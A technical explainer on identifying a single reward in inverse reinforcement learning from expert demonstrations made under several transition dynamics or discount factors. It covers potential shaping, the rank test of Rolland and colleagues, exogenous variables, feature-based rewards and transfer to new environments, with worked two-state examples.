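# Learning one reward from demonstrations made under several transition dynamics

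## Why demonstrations from one environment leave the reward undetermined

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward an agent pursues from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, which is a number for each thing the agent might do in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. In IRL, someone records an expert, such as a driver or a person steering a robot arm, and an algorithm looks for a reward under which the recorded behaviour makes sense. An early version of the problem dates to 1964, when the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked whether one could recover the cost function a controller minimises from its behaviour. Economists took up similar questions about preferences in the 1970s.

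People want to learn the reward rather than copy the behaviour because the reward should still apply when conditions change. For example, copying a driver's steering on dry roads only teaches a program to drive on dry roads, but with the driver's actual reward it could work out how to drive on ice. This requires the right reward, which demonstrations from one environment generally cannot identify, however many there are.

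### The model of the expert

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step, an agent in state s picks an action a, receives a reward r(s,a) and moves to a next state s' with a probability that depends only on s and a. These probabilities are the transition dynamics, and an environment is a setting with its own transition dynamics. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state.

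If the expert always takes the single best action, its behaviour reveals very little. It shows which action is best but not by how much, and a reward that is the same everywhere "explains" any behaviour at all. Much of the theory therefore assumes an entropy-regularised expert, which maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. Its policy has a simple form:

π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / λ ), where Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')].

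V(s) is the most the expert can expect from state s onwards, including the bonus. Q(s,a) is the same quantity when the expert begins with action a, E averages over next states, and λ is the weight on the bonus. The expert is more likely to choose better actions, but every action has a nonzero probability. This describes people only roughly, though it makes some sense, because someone who sometimes makes mistakes has reason to avoid plans that a mistake would ruin. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a traveller who takes the direct train although a route with several changes would be slightly faster if every connection held.

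This is useful for theory because the odds between two actions now show how much better one is than the other. That is much more information than a ranking gives, but still not enough to determine the reward.

### One free number per state

Take logarithms in the expert's policy and rearrange, and the reward stands alone on one side: it equals λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s')]. An observer can estimate π by counting how often the expert takes each action in each state. Nobody observes V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that the behaviour places no constraint on it. For any function v of the state whatever, the reward

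r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s')]

makes the observed policy optimal, and every reward that makes it optimal has this form. The proof puts the reward into the equation that the value function must satisfy. The chosen v solves that equation, and because γ is below 1 there is no other solution, so v is the value function and π is the policy that goes with it.

Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, the reward has n × k entries. The policy has only n × (k − 1) independent entries, since the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one per state. One combination of them adds the same constant to the reward everywhere, which never changes behavior. The reward can therefore be identified at best up to a constant, and demonstrations from a single environment leave another n − 1 numbers undetermined.

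More demonstrations from the same environment improve the estimate of π but do not constrain v any further. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) explains this in terms of curvature: changing the reward along certain directions does not change the expert's policy, so no number of demonstrations from that environment can determine the reward along those directions.

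An algorithm that returns one reward has therefore chosen a v, explicitly or implicitly. The simplest choice is v = 0, which gives r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) and so rewards the agent for doing what the expert did. Cao and colleagues point out that the widely used maximum-entropy approach to IRL in effect takes the value function to be constant, as though the demonstrator considered only the immediate reward.

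### Potential shaping

The free numbers were known earlier as a potential, a function Φ of the state. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found that adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s' leaves the resulting behaviour unchanged, whichever Φ is chosen. This is called potential shaping. Over a whole trajectory the additions cancel, because the γΦ(s') added on arriving in a state offsets the discounted Φ(s') subtracted on leaving it one step later. In the long run only −Φ of the starting state remains, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out. This is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies does not change. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) describes potential shaping as inflating the reward in one period and deflating it in the next.

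In Cao's formula, shaping the reward with Φ replaces v with v − Φ. So for rewards of the form r(s,a) and an entropy-regularised expert, demonstrations from one environment determine the reward exactly up to a shaping term for that environment.

### A two-state example

Suppose an environment has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. "Stay" keeps the agent in its current state, and "switch" moves it to the other. The discount factor is 0.9. The true reward is 1 for any action taken in state 1 and 0 for any action taken in state 0, so the agent should switch in state 0 and stay in state 1.

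We can shape this reward with a potential of 10 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. Switching from state 0 then earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Switching from state 1 earns 1 + 0 − 10 = −9. Staying in state 1 earns 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0, and staying in state 0 earns 0.

| State | Action | Leads to | True reward | Shaped reward | Leads to, once the actions are reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
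| 0 | switch | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | stay | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | switch | 0 | 1 | −9 | 1 |

The two reward columns are very different but produce the same behaviour. Starting in state 0, an agent that switches at once and then stays collects a discounted total of 9 under either reward, and one that waits a step before switching collects 8.1. An agent gains nothing extra under the shaped reward by going back and forth to collect the 9 repeatedly. A round trip from state 0 earns 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9, the same as under the true reward, where the 0.9 comes from the one step spent in state 1. An entropy-regularised expert also behaves identically under both rewards. With λ = 1, for example, it chooses with probability 0.71 the action that leads to state 1, from either state and under either reward. Observing the expert for longer therefore gives no ground for preferring one column to the other.

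The shaped reward can mislead a new agent if the two actions are then reversed, so that "stay" moves the agent to the other state and "switch" leaves it where it is. Each state and action label keeps the same reward, so "switch" in state 0 still gives 9, but it now returns the agent to state 0. An agent that starts there therefore chooses "switch" forever, for a discounted total of 90 under the learned reward and 0 under the true one. If it starts in state 1, it chooses "stay" to move to state 0. From state 0, an agent with the true reward would choose "stay" once to reach state 1, then keep choosing "switch" to remain there.

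This is consistent with the 1999 theorem that shaping is harmless under any dynamics, because the theorem concerns shaping terms that depend on the state the agent actually reaches. A reward of the form r(s,a) does not depend on the next state, so it can include the shaping term only as an average over next states under the old dynamics, and that average does not change when the dynamics do. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this argument for deterministic environments and then showed the effect in experiments. They generated random problems with 16 states and 4 actions, in which the true reward was 1 for acting in one particular state, and fitted a reward that could depend on state and action. The fit recovered a shaped reward. When they drew new transition probabilities and trained a policy on that reward, the policy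 did only marginally better than choosing actions at random. In a small maze where they moved the wall between training and test, agents trained on rewards of this kind headed along the old route, which was now blocked.

Letting the learned reward also depend on the next state does not solve the problem, and in one respect makes it worse. In the example, the event "press switch in state 0 and remain in state 0" never occurs before the reversal, so no demonstration constrains its reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this result. Wherever a second environment's dynamics differ from those of the training environment, any choice of expected values there is produced by some reward that fits the training environment perfectly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification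 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds that even a slight difference in the dynamics at a single state makes the worst-case error as large as possible.

Both results are less discouraging than they sound, because they rely on rewards that depend on the next state. For rewards of the form r(s,a), *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives conditions under which a reward learned from a single expert transfers to small changes in the dynamics, which do not include reversing every action.

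### Settling the matter by assumption

The reward can be determined from one environment by adding knowledge from elsewhere, such as the assumption that the reward depends on the state alone. This works in the two-state example because any shaping with different potentials in the two states makes the reward differ between "stay" and "switch", which a state-only reward does not allow. Fu and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for dynamics in which the states are suitably linked, and in their random problems the state-only reward gave optimal behaviour under the new transitions. However, a state-only reward cannot include a penalty for acting, such as for using fuel or effort, so the assumption is false if the expert cares about such things.

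A deadline can also help determine the reward. Suppose the task ends after a known number of steps, the reward does not change over time, and the observer knows the value of the final state. On the last step the expert considers only the immediate reward, while one step earlier it also considers the value of the state its action leads to. Comparing its behaviour at these two steps separates the immediate reward from the value of future states. Cao and colleagues give the exact conditions, which the two-state example meets with only two steps. Many tasks have no such deadline, or the expert does not act as if there were one.

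Others choose a reward by convention. For example, *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes the least-squares member of the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations. This gives a single reward, which is useful for studying estimation error, but the expert's true reward could be a different member of the set.

### What a second environment adds

Demonstrations under different dynamics can reduce the ambiguity. Each environment has its own shaping terms, because γ E[v(s')] − v(s) depends on where actions lead. A reward that differs from the true one by a shaping term of one environment will fit the expert's behaviour there, but it will fit the behaviour in a second environment only if the difference is also a shaping term of that environment. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's geometric description, the candidate rewards for each environment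 form a flat set that contains the true reward, and only the rewards in the intersection of the two sets fit both experts.

In the reversed environment, an expert with the true reward presses "stay" in state 0 with probability 0.71, because "stay" now leads to state 1. An expert with the shaped reward would favor "switch" there by odds of about 27 million to one, so a single "stay" in state 0 is practically enough to rule out the shaped reward.

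Demonstrations from the two environments together determine the reward up to a constant, which is as much as behaviour can determine. Suppose the difference between a wrong reward and the true one is a shaping term of the original environment with potential w, and also of the reversed one with potential u. Let D = w(1) − w(0) and D' = u(1) − u(0). Matching the entries for the two actions gives 0.1 D = 1.9 D' and 1.9 D = 0.1 D', so D = D' = 0. Both potentials are therefore constant, and so is the difference between the two rewards.

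Cao and colleagues proved that this holds for any pair of environments that differ in the right way, and that observing the expert under two different discount factors can serve the same purpose. Rolland and colleagues turned this criterion into a rank condition, a matrix test of whether exact expert policies in the given environments identify the reward up to a constant. Villin and colleagues mention that a robotics laboratory can create a second environment by changing the mass or friction of the objects on the table, and a driving simulator can do so by changing the road conditions. Both changes are inexpensive compared with a skilled human operator's time.

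### The assumptions

The argument needs more than a second batch of data. It needs the following to hold.

- Every expert pursues the same reward, which depends on the state and the action but not on the state the agent lands in.
- The environments share their states and their action labels.
- Each expert knows the dynamics of its own environment and has adapted to them.
- Each expert is entropy-regularised, with a λ and a discount factor that the observer knows.
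- The observer knows the dynamics of each environment, or can estimate them well.
- The demonstrations reach every state whose reward matters.

The second environment adds information only because of the condition on labels, which says that pressing the button marked "switch" is worth the same to the expert in both environments. If the actions in the reversed environment were renamed by their effects, so that "switch" again meant moving to the other state, the second environment would be identical to the first and would add no information. The condition is natural for a robot whose action is a motor torque, since the effort is the same whatever the load. When actions are descriptions such as "overtake", one has to check whether the description covers the same thing on a dry road and an icy one.

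A failure to adapt is more dangerous, because the data may give no sign of it. Suppose an expert moves to the reversed environment and, out of habit, keeps the same action probabilities. Exactly one reward, up to a constant, fits both sets of demonstrations perfectly. It is 0.9 higher for "switch" than for "stay" in state 0, and 0.9 higher for "stay" than for "switch" in state 1. This reward is wrong, because it implies that the expert cares about which action to take and has no interest in being in state 1. Milder lapses do less harm than ignoring a reversal of the controls, which is very far from optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, and Villin and colleagues, both show that their guarantees still hold for imperfect experts, with an extra error term that reflects how far the experts are from optimal.

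Errors in the assumed dynamics matter because the observer uses those dynamics to subtract the value of future states from the expert's preferences. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* finds that even mild errors in the transition probabilities or the discount factor can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. These are worst-case results, and the one for transition probabilities relies on rewards that depend on the next state. They are still a reason to measure the dynamics carefully before drawing conclusions from differences in behaviour.

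### One reward under many dynamics, or many rewards under one

Research on "multi-task" IRL also combines demonstrations from several sources, but unlike in the approach described here, the reward varies with the task. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider many agents who act in the same environment with different rewards, and ask how each would respond if the environment changed. In their example, a rail operator shuts a line, and commuters who weigh speed, cost and crowding differently re-route in different ways. The method assumes that the agents' policies share a low-dimensional structure, which lets it predict how one commuter would behave at a station that only others have used.

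That improves coverage but does not remove the ambiguity from shaping. All the commuters face the same dynamics, so the same shaping terms can be added to any commuter's reward. Each new commuter also has a separate reward, which adds another free number for every state. Tran and colleagues therefore normalise the reward by assuming that, in each state, a specified weighted average of it over actions equals a known value. This gives one equation per state, as many as there are free numbers.

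If the known values are right, so is the recovered reward. In the two-state example, they would have to be 1 higher in state 1 than in state 0, which is what the observer set out to learn about the expert. Setting the plain average to zero in both states gives a reward of 0.45 for the action that leads to state 1 in the original environment and −0.45 for the other. If the actions are reversed, an agent that maximises this reward goes to state 0 and stays there, as it did with the shaped reward.

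When the dynamics vary and the reward stays fixed, by contrast, there is only one unknown reward, and each environment can rule out some of the candidates. A data set may contain both kinds of variation, sometimes with no record of which task or environment each demonstration came from. Methods for that case infer a latent context, an unobserved variable that says which task or dynamics produced a demonstration. If such a method lets the reward vary with the context, it can attribute differences in driving to the drivers' preferences when only the road surface differed.

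## Checking whether the environments together determine the reward

Whether a set of environments can determine the reward depends only on their dynamics and discount factors, so one can check it before recording any demonstrations. A few lines of algebra are enough for two states, but problems with hundreds of states need a general test. In this section, the observer knows each expert's policy exactly in every state, as well as the dynamics, the discount factors and the weight λ on randomness. This is the best case, so an ambiguity that remains here will remain with any amount of real data.

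### The condition on a pair of environments

As the previous section showed, a wrong reward fits both experts only if it differs from the true one by a shaping term of both environments. Let γ₁ be the discount factor in the first environment and E₁ the average over next states under its dynamics, and likewise γ₂ and E₂ for the second. The pair leaves an ambiguity whenever there are potentials w and u such that

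w(s) − γ₁E₁[w(s')] = u(s) − γ₂E₂[u(s')] for every state s and every action a.

Constant functions always satisfy this equation. If w equals c everywhere, the left side is (1 − γ₁)c, and a suitable constant u makes the right side equal to it. These solutions only add a constant to the reward. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if the equation has no other solutions. They proved that for such a pair, at most one reward, up to a constant, fits both experts. If the experts want different things, there may be no reward that fits both.

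With |S| states and |A| actions, the condition is a system of |S| × |A| equations in 2|S| unknowns, the values of w and u. Cao and colleagues conclude that two environments are typically enough if the actions have sufficiently varied effects. But they gave no procedure for checking a particular pair, and their experiments did not check it either, as Rolland and colleagues point out.

### The rank test

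Rolland and colleagues turned the condition into a calculation. Let T₁(a) be the table of transition probabilities for action a in the first environment, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. Multiplying it by a function v of the state gives the average of v over next states. With I for the identity matrix, the formula for the reward from the previous section becomes, for all states at once,

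r(·,a) = λ log π₁(a|·) + (I − γ₁T₁(a)) v₁,

where v₁ is the first expert's unknown value function. The second expert pursues the same reward, so the same formula with π₂, γ₂, T₂ and v₂ must give the same result. Setting the two equal and moving the policies to one side gives

(I − γ₁T₁(a)) v₁ − (I − γ₂T₂(a)) v₂ = λ log π₂(a|·) − λ log π₁(a|·).

The observer knows everything here except v₁ and v₂. Stacking the equations for all the actions produces one linear system, whose matrix has |S| × |A| rows and 2|S| columns. Each action contributes the rows

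[ I − γ₁T₁(a), I − γ₂T₂(a) ],

without the minus sign, which makes no difference to the rank. The rank is the largest number of columns of which none is a combination of the others. It can never reach 2|S|, because the constant solutions are always there. The theorem is that the two experts' policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2|S| − 1.

If the rank is 2|S| − 1, the system fixes v₁ up to a constant, and the formula then gives the reward. If the rank is lower, the observer can add some non-constant function to v₁ and a matching one to v₂ without violating any equation, which produces a different reward that fits both experts equally well. The shortfall from 2|S| − 1 equals the number of independent directions in which the reward can still vary, apart from the constant.

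No policy appears in the matrix, so a laboratory considering two simulator settings can compute the rank before deciding whether to hire the operator. The test also does not depend on the exact form of the experts' randomness. Rolland and colleagues show that it stays the same if the entropy bonus is replaced by any other strongly convex, differentiable function of the policy. The test does not cover an expert that always takes its best action, or one that does so except for an occasional random action.

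Solving the system requires the policies. With 18 states and 5 actions, there are 90 equations and 35 unknowns, so if the experts have different rewards, usually no choice of v₁ and v₂ will satisfy every equation. An unsolvable system is a useful warning that the experts may not share a reward. But this check does not detect the expert from the previous section who fails to adapt, because identical policies make the right-hand side zero, and constant value functions then solve every equation.

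The formulas above are safer to implement than the pseudocode that Rolland and colleagues published. The pseudocode reverses the signs of the value terms in the final reward, and it inverts a matrix that the constant solution always makes singular. A least-squares solver that returns the solution with the smallest norm avoids the inversion.

### Two states with unreliable actions

The previous section paired the two-state environment with one in which the two actions swap their effects. A smaller change is to make the actions unreliable. Suppose each action in the second environment fails 20% of the time, where a failed "stay" switches the state and a failed "switch" leaves it unchanged. The discount factor is 0.9 in both environments.

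Each column of the matrix is the shaping term for a potential of 1 in one state and 0 in the other:

| State and action | Reliable, potential in state 0 | Reliable, potential in state 1 | Unreliable, potential in state 0 | Unreliable, potential in state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, stay | 0.1 | 0 | 0.28 | −0.18 |
| 1, stay | 0 | 0.1 | −0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0, switch | 1 | −0.9 | 0.82 | −0.72 |
| 1, switch | −0.9 | 1 | −0.72 | 0.82 |

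For example, trying to stay in state 0 in the unreliable environment leads to state 1 with probability 0.2, so a potential of 1 at state 1 contributes −0.9 × 0.2 = −0.18.

The first two columns add up to 0.1 in every row, and so do the last two. This is the constant solution, and it limits the rank to 3. To check that the rank is no lower, let D be the potential in state 1 minus the potential in state 0 in the reliable environment, and D' the same difference in the unreliable one. In state 0, shaping adds more to the reward for "stay" than for "switch", by 0.9D in the reliable environment and 0.54D' in the unreliable one. These amounts are equal only if D' is about 1.67 times D. Shaping also adds more to the reward for "stay" in state 1 than in state 0, by 0.1D in the reliable environment and 0.46D' in the unreliable one. These are equal only if D' is about 0.22 times D. Both conditions hold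 only if D and D' are zero, which leaves only the constant solution. The rank is therefore 3, which is 2 × 2 − 1, and two environments suffice.

The same comparisons recover the reward. With λ = 1, the expert with the true reward chooses the action that normally leads to state 1 with probability 0.71 in the reliable environment, as before, and 0.63 in the unreliable one. The log odds are 0.9 and 0.54. Let D and D' be the differences in value between the two states in the reliable and unreliable environments. In state 0, the reward for "switch" exceeds the reward for "stay" by 0.9 − 0.9D according to the first expert and by 0.54 − 0.54D' according to the second. The reward for "stay" is higher in state 1 than in state 0, by 0.9 + 0.1D according to the first expert and by 0.54 + 0.46D' according to the second. The two experts agree on both differences only if D = D' = 1. Substituting these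 values gives a difference of 0 between the two actions and 1 between the two states, which is the true reward. An expert with the shaped reward of the previous section would have chosen the action towards state 1 with probability 0.98 in the unreliable environment, instead of 0.63.

The second environment's contribution is even easier to see if its actions fail half the time. Both actions then lead to either state with equal probability, so the expert has no reason to consider the future when choosing. It presses the two buttons equally often, which shows that they earn the same immediate reward. Its preference for state 1 in the reliable environment must then come entirely from the value of being in that state. *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) uses a similar pair of settings in one of its proofs, one where actions do not affect the future and one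 where they do.

### Why random pairs pass

Rolland and colleagues computed the rank for 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions. In every case the rank was 35, the required 2 × 18 − 1, and the reward they recovered matched the true one up to a constant.

A lemma by Liu and Lin explains why a hundred random draws produced no exception. They start with a pair of environments that passes the check. In the first, no action changes the state. The second is the same except that one action moves the agent one step around a cycle through all the states. Comparing an action that does nothing in either environment forces w and u to be equal, and comparing the cycling action forces w to be equal in consecutive states, and therefore constant. For any other pair, the rank is too low only if certain polynomials in the transition probabilities are all zero. At least one of these polynomials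 is nonzero for the example pair, so it can be zero for only a negligible fraction of pairs, and probabilities drawn at random from a continuous distribution will practically never make it zero.

This makes the random problems weak evidence about real ones. A road in January and the same road in July share their layout, traffic lights and most of their physics, and shared structure like this can put a pair of environments exactly on the thin set.

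The second experiment by Rolland and colleagues used a more structured environment, a grid of 100 cells on which an agent moves up, down, left or right. With probability 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other, the agent moved to a random neighbouring cell instead of making its intended move. Each cell had its own reward, and the agent also incurred a penalty of 30 for moving right, 20 for moving down and 10 for moving left, so it would have been wrong to assume that rewards depend on the state alone. The rank condition held, and the method recovered the reward, including the penalties, up to a constant. Changing the amount of noise changes the effect of every action in every cell, as in the two-state example, which is favourable for recovering the reward.

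### Local changes and further environments

A local change in the dynamics narrows down the reward much less. For example, a building might have ten rooms, and a second environment might differ from the first only in that some moves that ended in room A now end in room B. Any potential that assigns rooms A and B the same value produces identical shaping terms in both environments. The first environment alone leaves nine free directions in the reward besides the constant, and adding the second removes at most one of them. If each additional environment redirects moves between just one pair of rooms, determining the reward takes at least ten environments in all.

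The test extends to any number of environments. Each new one adds |S| columns for its value function and a block of rows comparing it with the first environment. For n environments, the required rank is n|S| − 1. The environments pass when no non-constant function is a shaping term in all of them. A set of environments can pass even if every pair in it fails, as with ten suitable environments in the building example.

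Besides shaping, Villin and colleagues list a second source of ambiguity in the reward, namely states that the agent cannot reach. The rank test does not account for this because it assumes that the expert's policy is known in every state. If a new environment closes off part of the building, its experts provide no information about the rooms behind the closed door, so the matrix must omit the corresponding rows.

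Other agents can also make the dynamics vary. A driver faces different dynamics when the surrounding traffic is more cautious, and that traffic can serve as a second environment if the driver's reward doesn't depend on what the others do. Liu and Lin study the harder case of a firm that decides whether to enter a market and whose profit may depend in any way on what its rival does at that moment. They prove that watching the firm face different rivals, however many, is never enough to determine the reward if the rules for how today's actions change tomorrow's market stay the same. Those rules must vary too. In their smallest example, with two states and two actions for each firm, the observer needs two sets of rules and three rival policies.

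### Two discount factors in one environment

The matrix includes the discount factors, so the experts can also differ in patience while they act in the same environment. The equation that w and u must satisfy then rearranges to

w − u = T(a)(γ₁w − γ₂u) for every action a.

The left side does not depend on the action, so γ₁w − γ₂u must have the same expected value at the next step whichever action the agent takes. If only constant functions have this property, then γ₁w − γ₂u and w − u are both constant, and because γ₁ and γ₂ differ, so are w and u. To write the condition in matrix form, one subtracts the transition table of each other action from that of the first and stacks the differences. Rolland and colleagues proved that two different discount factors determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank |S| − 1.

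In the reliable two-state environment, "stay" and "switch" lead to different states, so the expected value of any non-constant function differs between the two actions and the condition holds. An expert there would head for state 1 with probability 0.62 if its discount factor were 0.5, and 0.71 if it were 0.9. The noisy grid also meets the condition, and Rolland and colleagues again recovered the reward up to a constant when they kept the noise fixed and changed only the discount factor. They note that this condition is the same one under which a single expert is enough to determine a reward that depends only on the state.

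But the observer must know both discount factors. According to *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025), John Rust showed in 1994 that the discount factor is not identifiable in models of this kind without additional restrictions, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that choice probabilities alone cannot separate it from current payoffs. The observer therefore needs to get both values from outside the demonstrations, and knowing only that one investor is more patient than another is not enough. An experimenter can change the effective discount factor by a known ratio by ending each episode with a fixed probability at every step, but must still find the original value. For most purposes, changing the dynamics is more practical, because one can measure dynamics without assuming anything about what the expert wants.

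### When part of the state is beyond anyone's control

Some pairs of environments fail to determine the reward for a reason that adding more environments cannot fix. Suppose that the state in the two-state example is the weather, with 0 for dry and 1 for wet, and that the agent's actions do not affect it. In one environment, the weather stays the same from one step to the next 90% of the time. In the other, it is wet or dry with equal probability at every step.

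"Stay" and "switch" now have the same transition probabilities, so every shaping term is the same for both actions. For a potential of 1 in state 1, in the row order of the earlier table, the shaping term is (−0.09, 0.19, −0.09, 0.19) in the first climate and (−0.45, 0.55, −0.45, 0.55) in the second. Each is a combination of a constant and the vector (0, 1, 0, 1), which represents a bonus for wet weather. The rank is therefore 2, but the test requires 3. A third climate would raise the rank to 4 and the required rank to 5, and even with a hundred climates the rank would be one too low.

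An expert who earns 1 in wet weather and 0 in dry weather, whichever button it presses, has no reason to prefer either button because it cannot affect the weather. It therefore presses the two buttons equally often, and so does an expert who earns 1 in dry weather and 0 in wet weather.

Rolland and colleagues proved this in general for an exogenous variable, which they define as a part of the state whose next value depends only on its own previous value. The variable may affect everything else, and its behaviour may differ between environments. Choose any bonus c(e) that depends only on the value e of the exogenous variable. In each environment there is a potential w, also a function of e alone, that solves

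w(e) − γE[w(e')] = c(e),

because with γ below 1 this system always has exactly one solution. The potential differs from one environment to the next, but the resulting shaping term is c(e) in all of them. Every such bonus is therefore invisible everywhere. If the variable takes m values, at least m − 1 directions of the reward remain free besides the constant, however many experts the observer watches.

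Exogenous variables are common. Rolland and colleagues mention customer demand, stock markets and the weather in wildfire management. Their main example is a standard model of corporate investment from a 2012 survey by Ilya Strebulaev and Toni Whited. A firm's state consists of its capital and its current productivity, and at each step it chooses a rate of investment. Productivity drifts and is subject to random shocks that the firm cannot influence. Capital and productivity each have 20 possible values, which gives 400 states. The two environments differed in the standard deviation of the shocks, which was 0.02 in one and 0.04 in the other. The rank was 552, below the required 799.

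Of the shortfall of 247, the exogenous variable, productivity, accounts for only 19 missing directions, because it has 20 levels. Capital accounts for another 19, because it follows the same rule in both environments, so any potential that depends on capital alone has the same shaping term in both. The rest must come from other similarities between the two environments. To reduce the shortfall, one would have to vary how capital behaves, for instance how fast it wears out, and then recompute the rank.

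The theorem applies only if the variable is exogenous in every environment. In the two-state example, combining either climate with one environment in which the buttons control the state raises the rank to the required 3. Similarly, a person's choice between a wet and a dry city reveals a preference that can't be observed if they always stay in one place. If no such environment is available, the observer can assume more about the reward or try to identify less than all of it.

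### Restricting the reward to known features

If the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as fuel used and distance covered, the observer only has to learn the d weights. A wrong reward can then explain the demonstrations only if its difference from the true reward is a shaping term in every environment and also a weighted sum of the features.

Rolland and colleagues add this requirement to the matrix as d further columns and a second block of rows. Suppose there are two environments and no redundant features. If some weighted sum of the features is constant, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2|S| + d − 1. If no weighted sum is constant, a rank of 2|S| + d is enough to recover the reward exactly, because adding a constant to the reward would take it outside the permitted class.

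If the reward is a weighted sum of few enough features, even one environment may be enough to determine it. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the condition. For a problem without safety constraints, no weighted sum of the features can be a shaping term unless all the weights are zero. In the weather example, suppose the expert cares only about the effort of pressing "switch". Shaping terms there depend only on the weather and effort depends only on the action, so the observer can infer the weight on effort directly from how much more often the expert presses "stay". If a feature for wet weather is added, its weight is still undetermined. The features help by excluding rewards that the demonstrations could not exclude, so the result depends on having good reasons to leave those rewards out.

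For the investment model, Rolland and colleagues used three features that an analyst could take from a company's accounts: output, capital after depreciation, and investment. Their true weights were 1, 1 and −1. The rank was 803, which is 2 × 400 + 3, and Rolland and colleagues recovered the weights exactly. Without features, 247 directions of the reward had remained undetermined.

This success looks fragile. In the model's equations, next period's capital k' is the sum of the second and third features. If current capital k is used as a potential, the shaping term is k − γk', which is a weighted sum of the same two features. This term is identical in both environments because the size of the productivity shocks does not affect how capital accumulates. On the equations as written, one could therefore raise the weight on existing capital and lower the weight on investment in the right proportion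 without changing the firm's behaviour in either environment. The rank can be full only because the experiment puts capital on a grid of 20 values, where rounding and the ends of the grid break the exact relation. A finer grid should bring the experiment closer to this ambiguity, and an analyst with real accounts would do better to find an environment with a different depreciation rate. Distinguishing a comfortably full rank from a barely full one is a separate problem, which becomes pressing once the policies and dynamics are only estimates.

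### Asking only for transfer to a named environment

Often the goal is a good policy in a third environment whose dynamics are already known, such as a factory where the robot will work next month, rather than the reward itself. Ambiguity in the reward is then harmless if it doesn't affect which policies are good in that environment.

Rolland and colleagues say that two environments generalise to a third if every reward that fits the first two experts also produces an optimal policy in the third environment. Their test compares the rank for the two observed environments with the rank for all three. Adding the third environment introduces |S| unknowns, the values of its value function, and always raises the rank by at least |S|. The first two environments generalise to the third if and only if the rank rises by exactly |S|. Demonstrations from the third environment would then remove none of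 the remaining ambiguity, so every reward that fits the first two experts is equivalent to the true one there. If the rank rises by more, at least one reward fits both experts perfectly but leads to a suboptimal policy in the third environment.

In the weather example, the two climates have rank 2. Adding a third climate raises the rank to 4, an increase of exactly |S| = 2, so the learned reward transfers. The reward may well include a spurious bonus for dry weather, but this doesn't affect the agent's behavior because the agent cannot change the weather. Adding the original environment instead, where the buttons do control the state, raises the rank to 5, an increase of 3, so the learned reward may not transfer. For example, a reward of 5 for being in state 0 fits the demonstrations from both climates as well as the true reward does, but an agent with that reward will go to state 0 and stay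 there once it can control the state. Information missing from the demonstrations can therefore matter when the new environment gives an agent more control than its demonstrators had.

Rolland and colleagues tested this on a larger scale with a windy gridworld, which adds a wind direction to the state of the noisy grid, for 400 states in all. At each step the wind pushes the agent one cell further, in a direction drawn anew from a fixed distribution. Because the wind is exogenous, the reward is not identifiable. The experts faced different wind distributions. Each additional expert reduced the ambiguity until there were four, and more experts did not reduce it further. With four or more experts, the transfer condition also held for new wind distributions. A policy trained on the reward learned from four experts, under a wind distribution that none of them had faced, matched the optimal policy,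 although the learned reward visibly differed from the true one.

They conjecture that four is related to the number of wind directions. That is plausible, since 100 cells and 400 states imply four directions. The transition probabilities under any wind are a weighted sum of four fixed tables, one for each direction, so those under a fifth wind distribution are a combination of those under four suitably different ones. If so, a grid with eight wind directions would need about eight experts. The result is specific to changes in the wind. If the third environment had a new wall instead, one would have to compute the ranks again before relying on the learned reward there.

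In the investment model, demonstrations from experts who faced shocks of 0.02 and 0.04 were enough to predict the optimal policy in a third environment with shocks of 0.6. The ranks satisfied the condition, and the policy trained on the learned reward agreed with the optimal one. The 247 free directions therefore did not affect this forecast. They would affect a forecast about a change in depreciation, for example, if that change altered the shaping terms that the first two environments share.

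A reward learned from two experts who share an environment and differ only in discount factor does not always predict the behavior of an expert with a third discount factor. Rolland and colleagues proved that it does when at least one action commutes with all the others, which means that taking it before or after another action leads to the same distribution over states. Without this property the transfer can fail, and they give an example with three states and two actions in which the rank rises by one more than it should. On the windy grid, the transfer worked even though moves do not commute at the edges, where they can be blocked.

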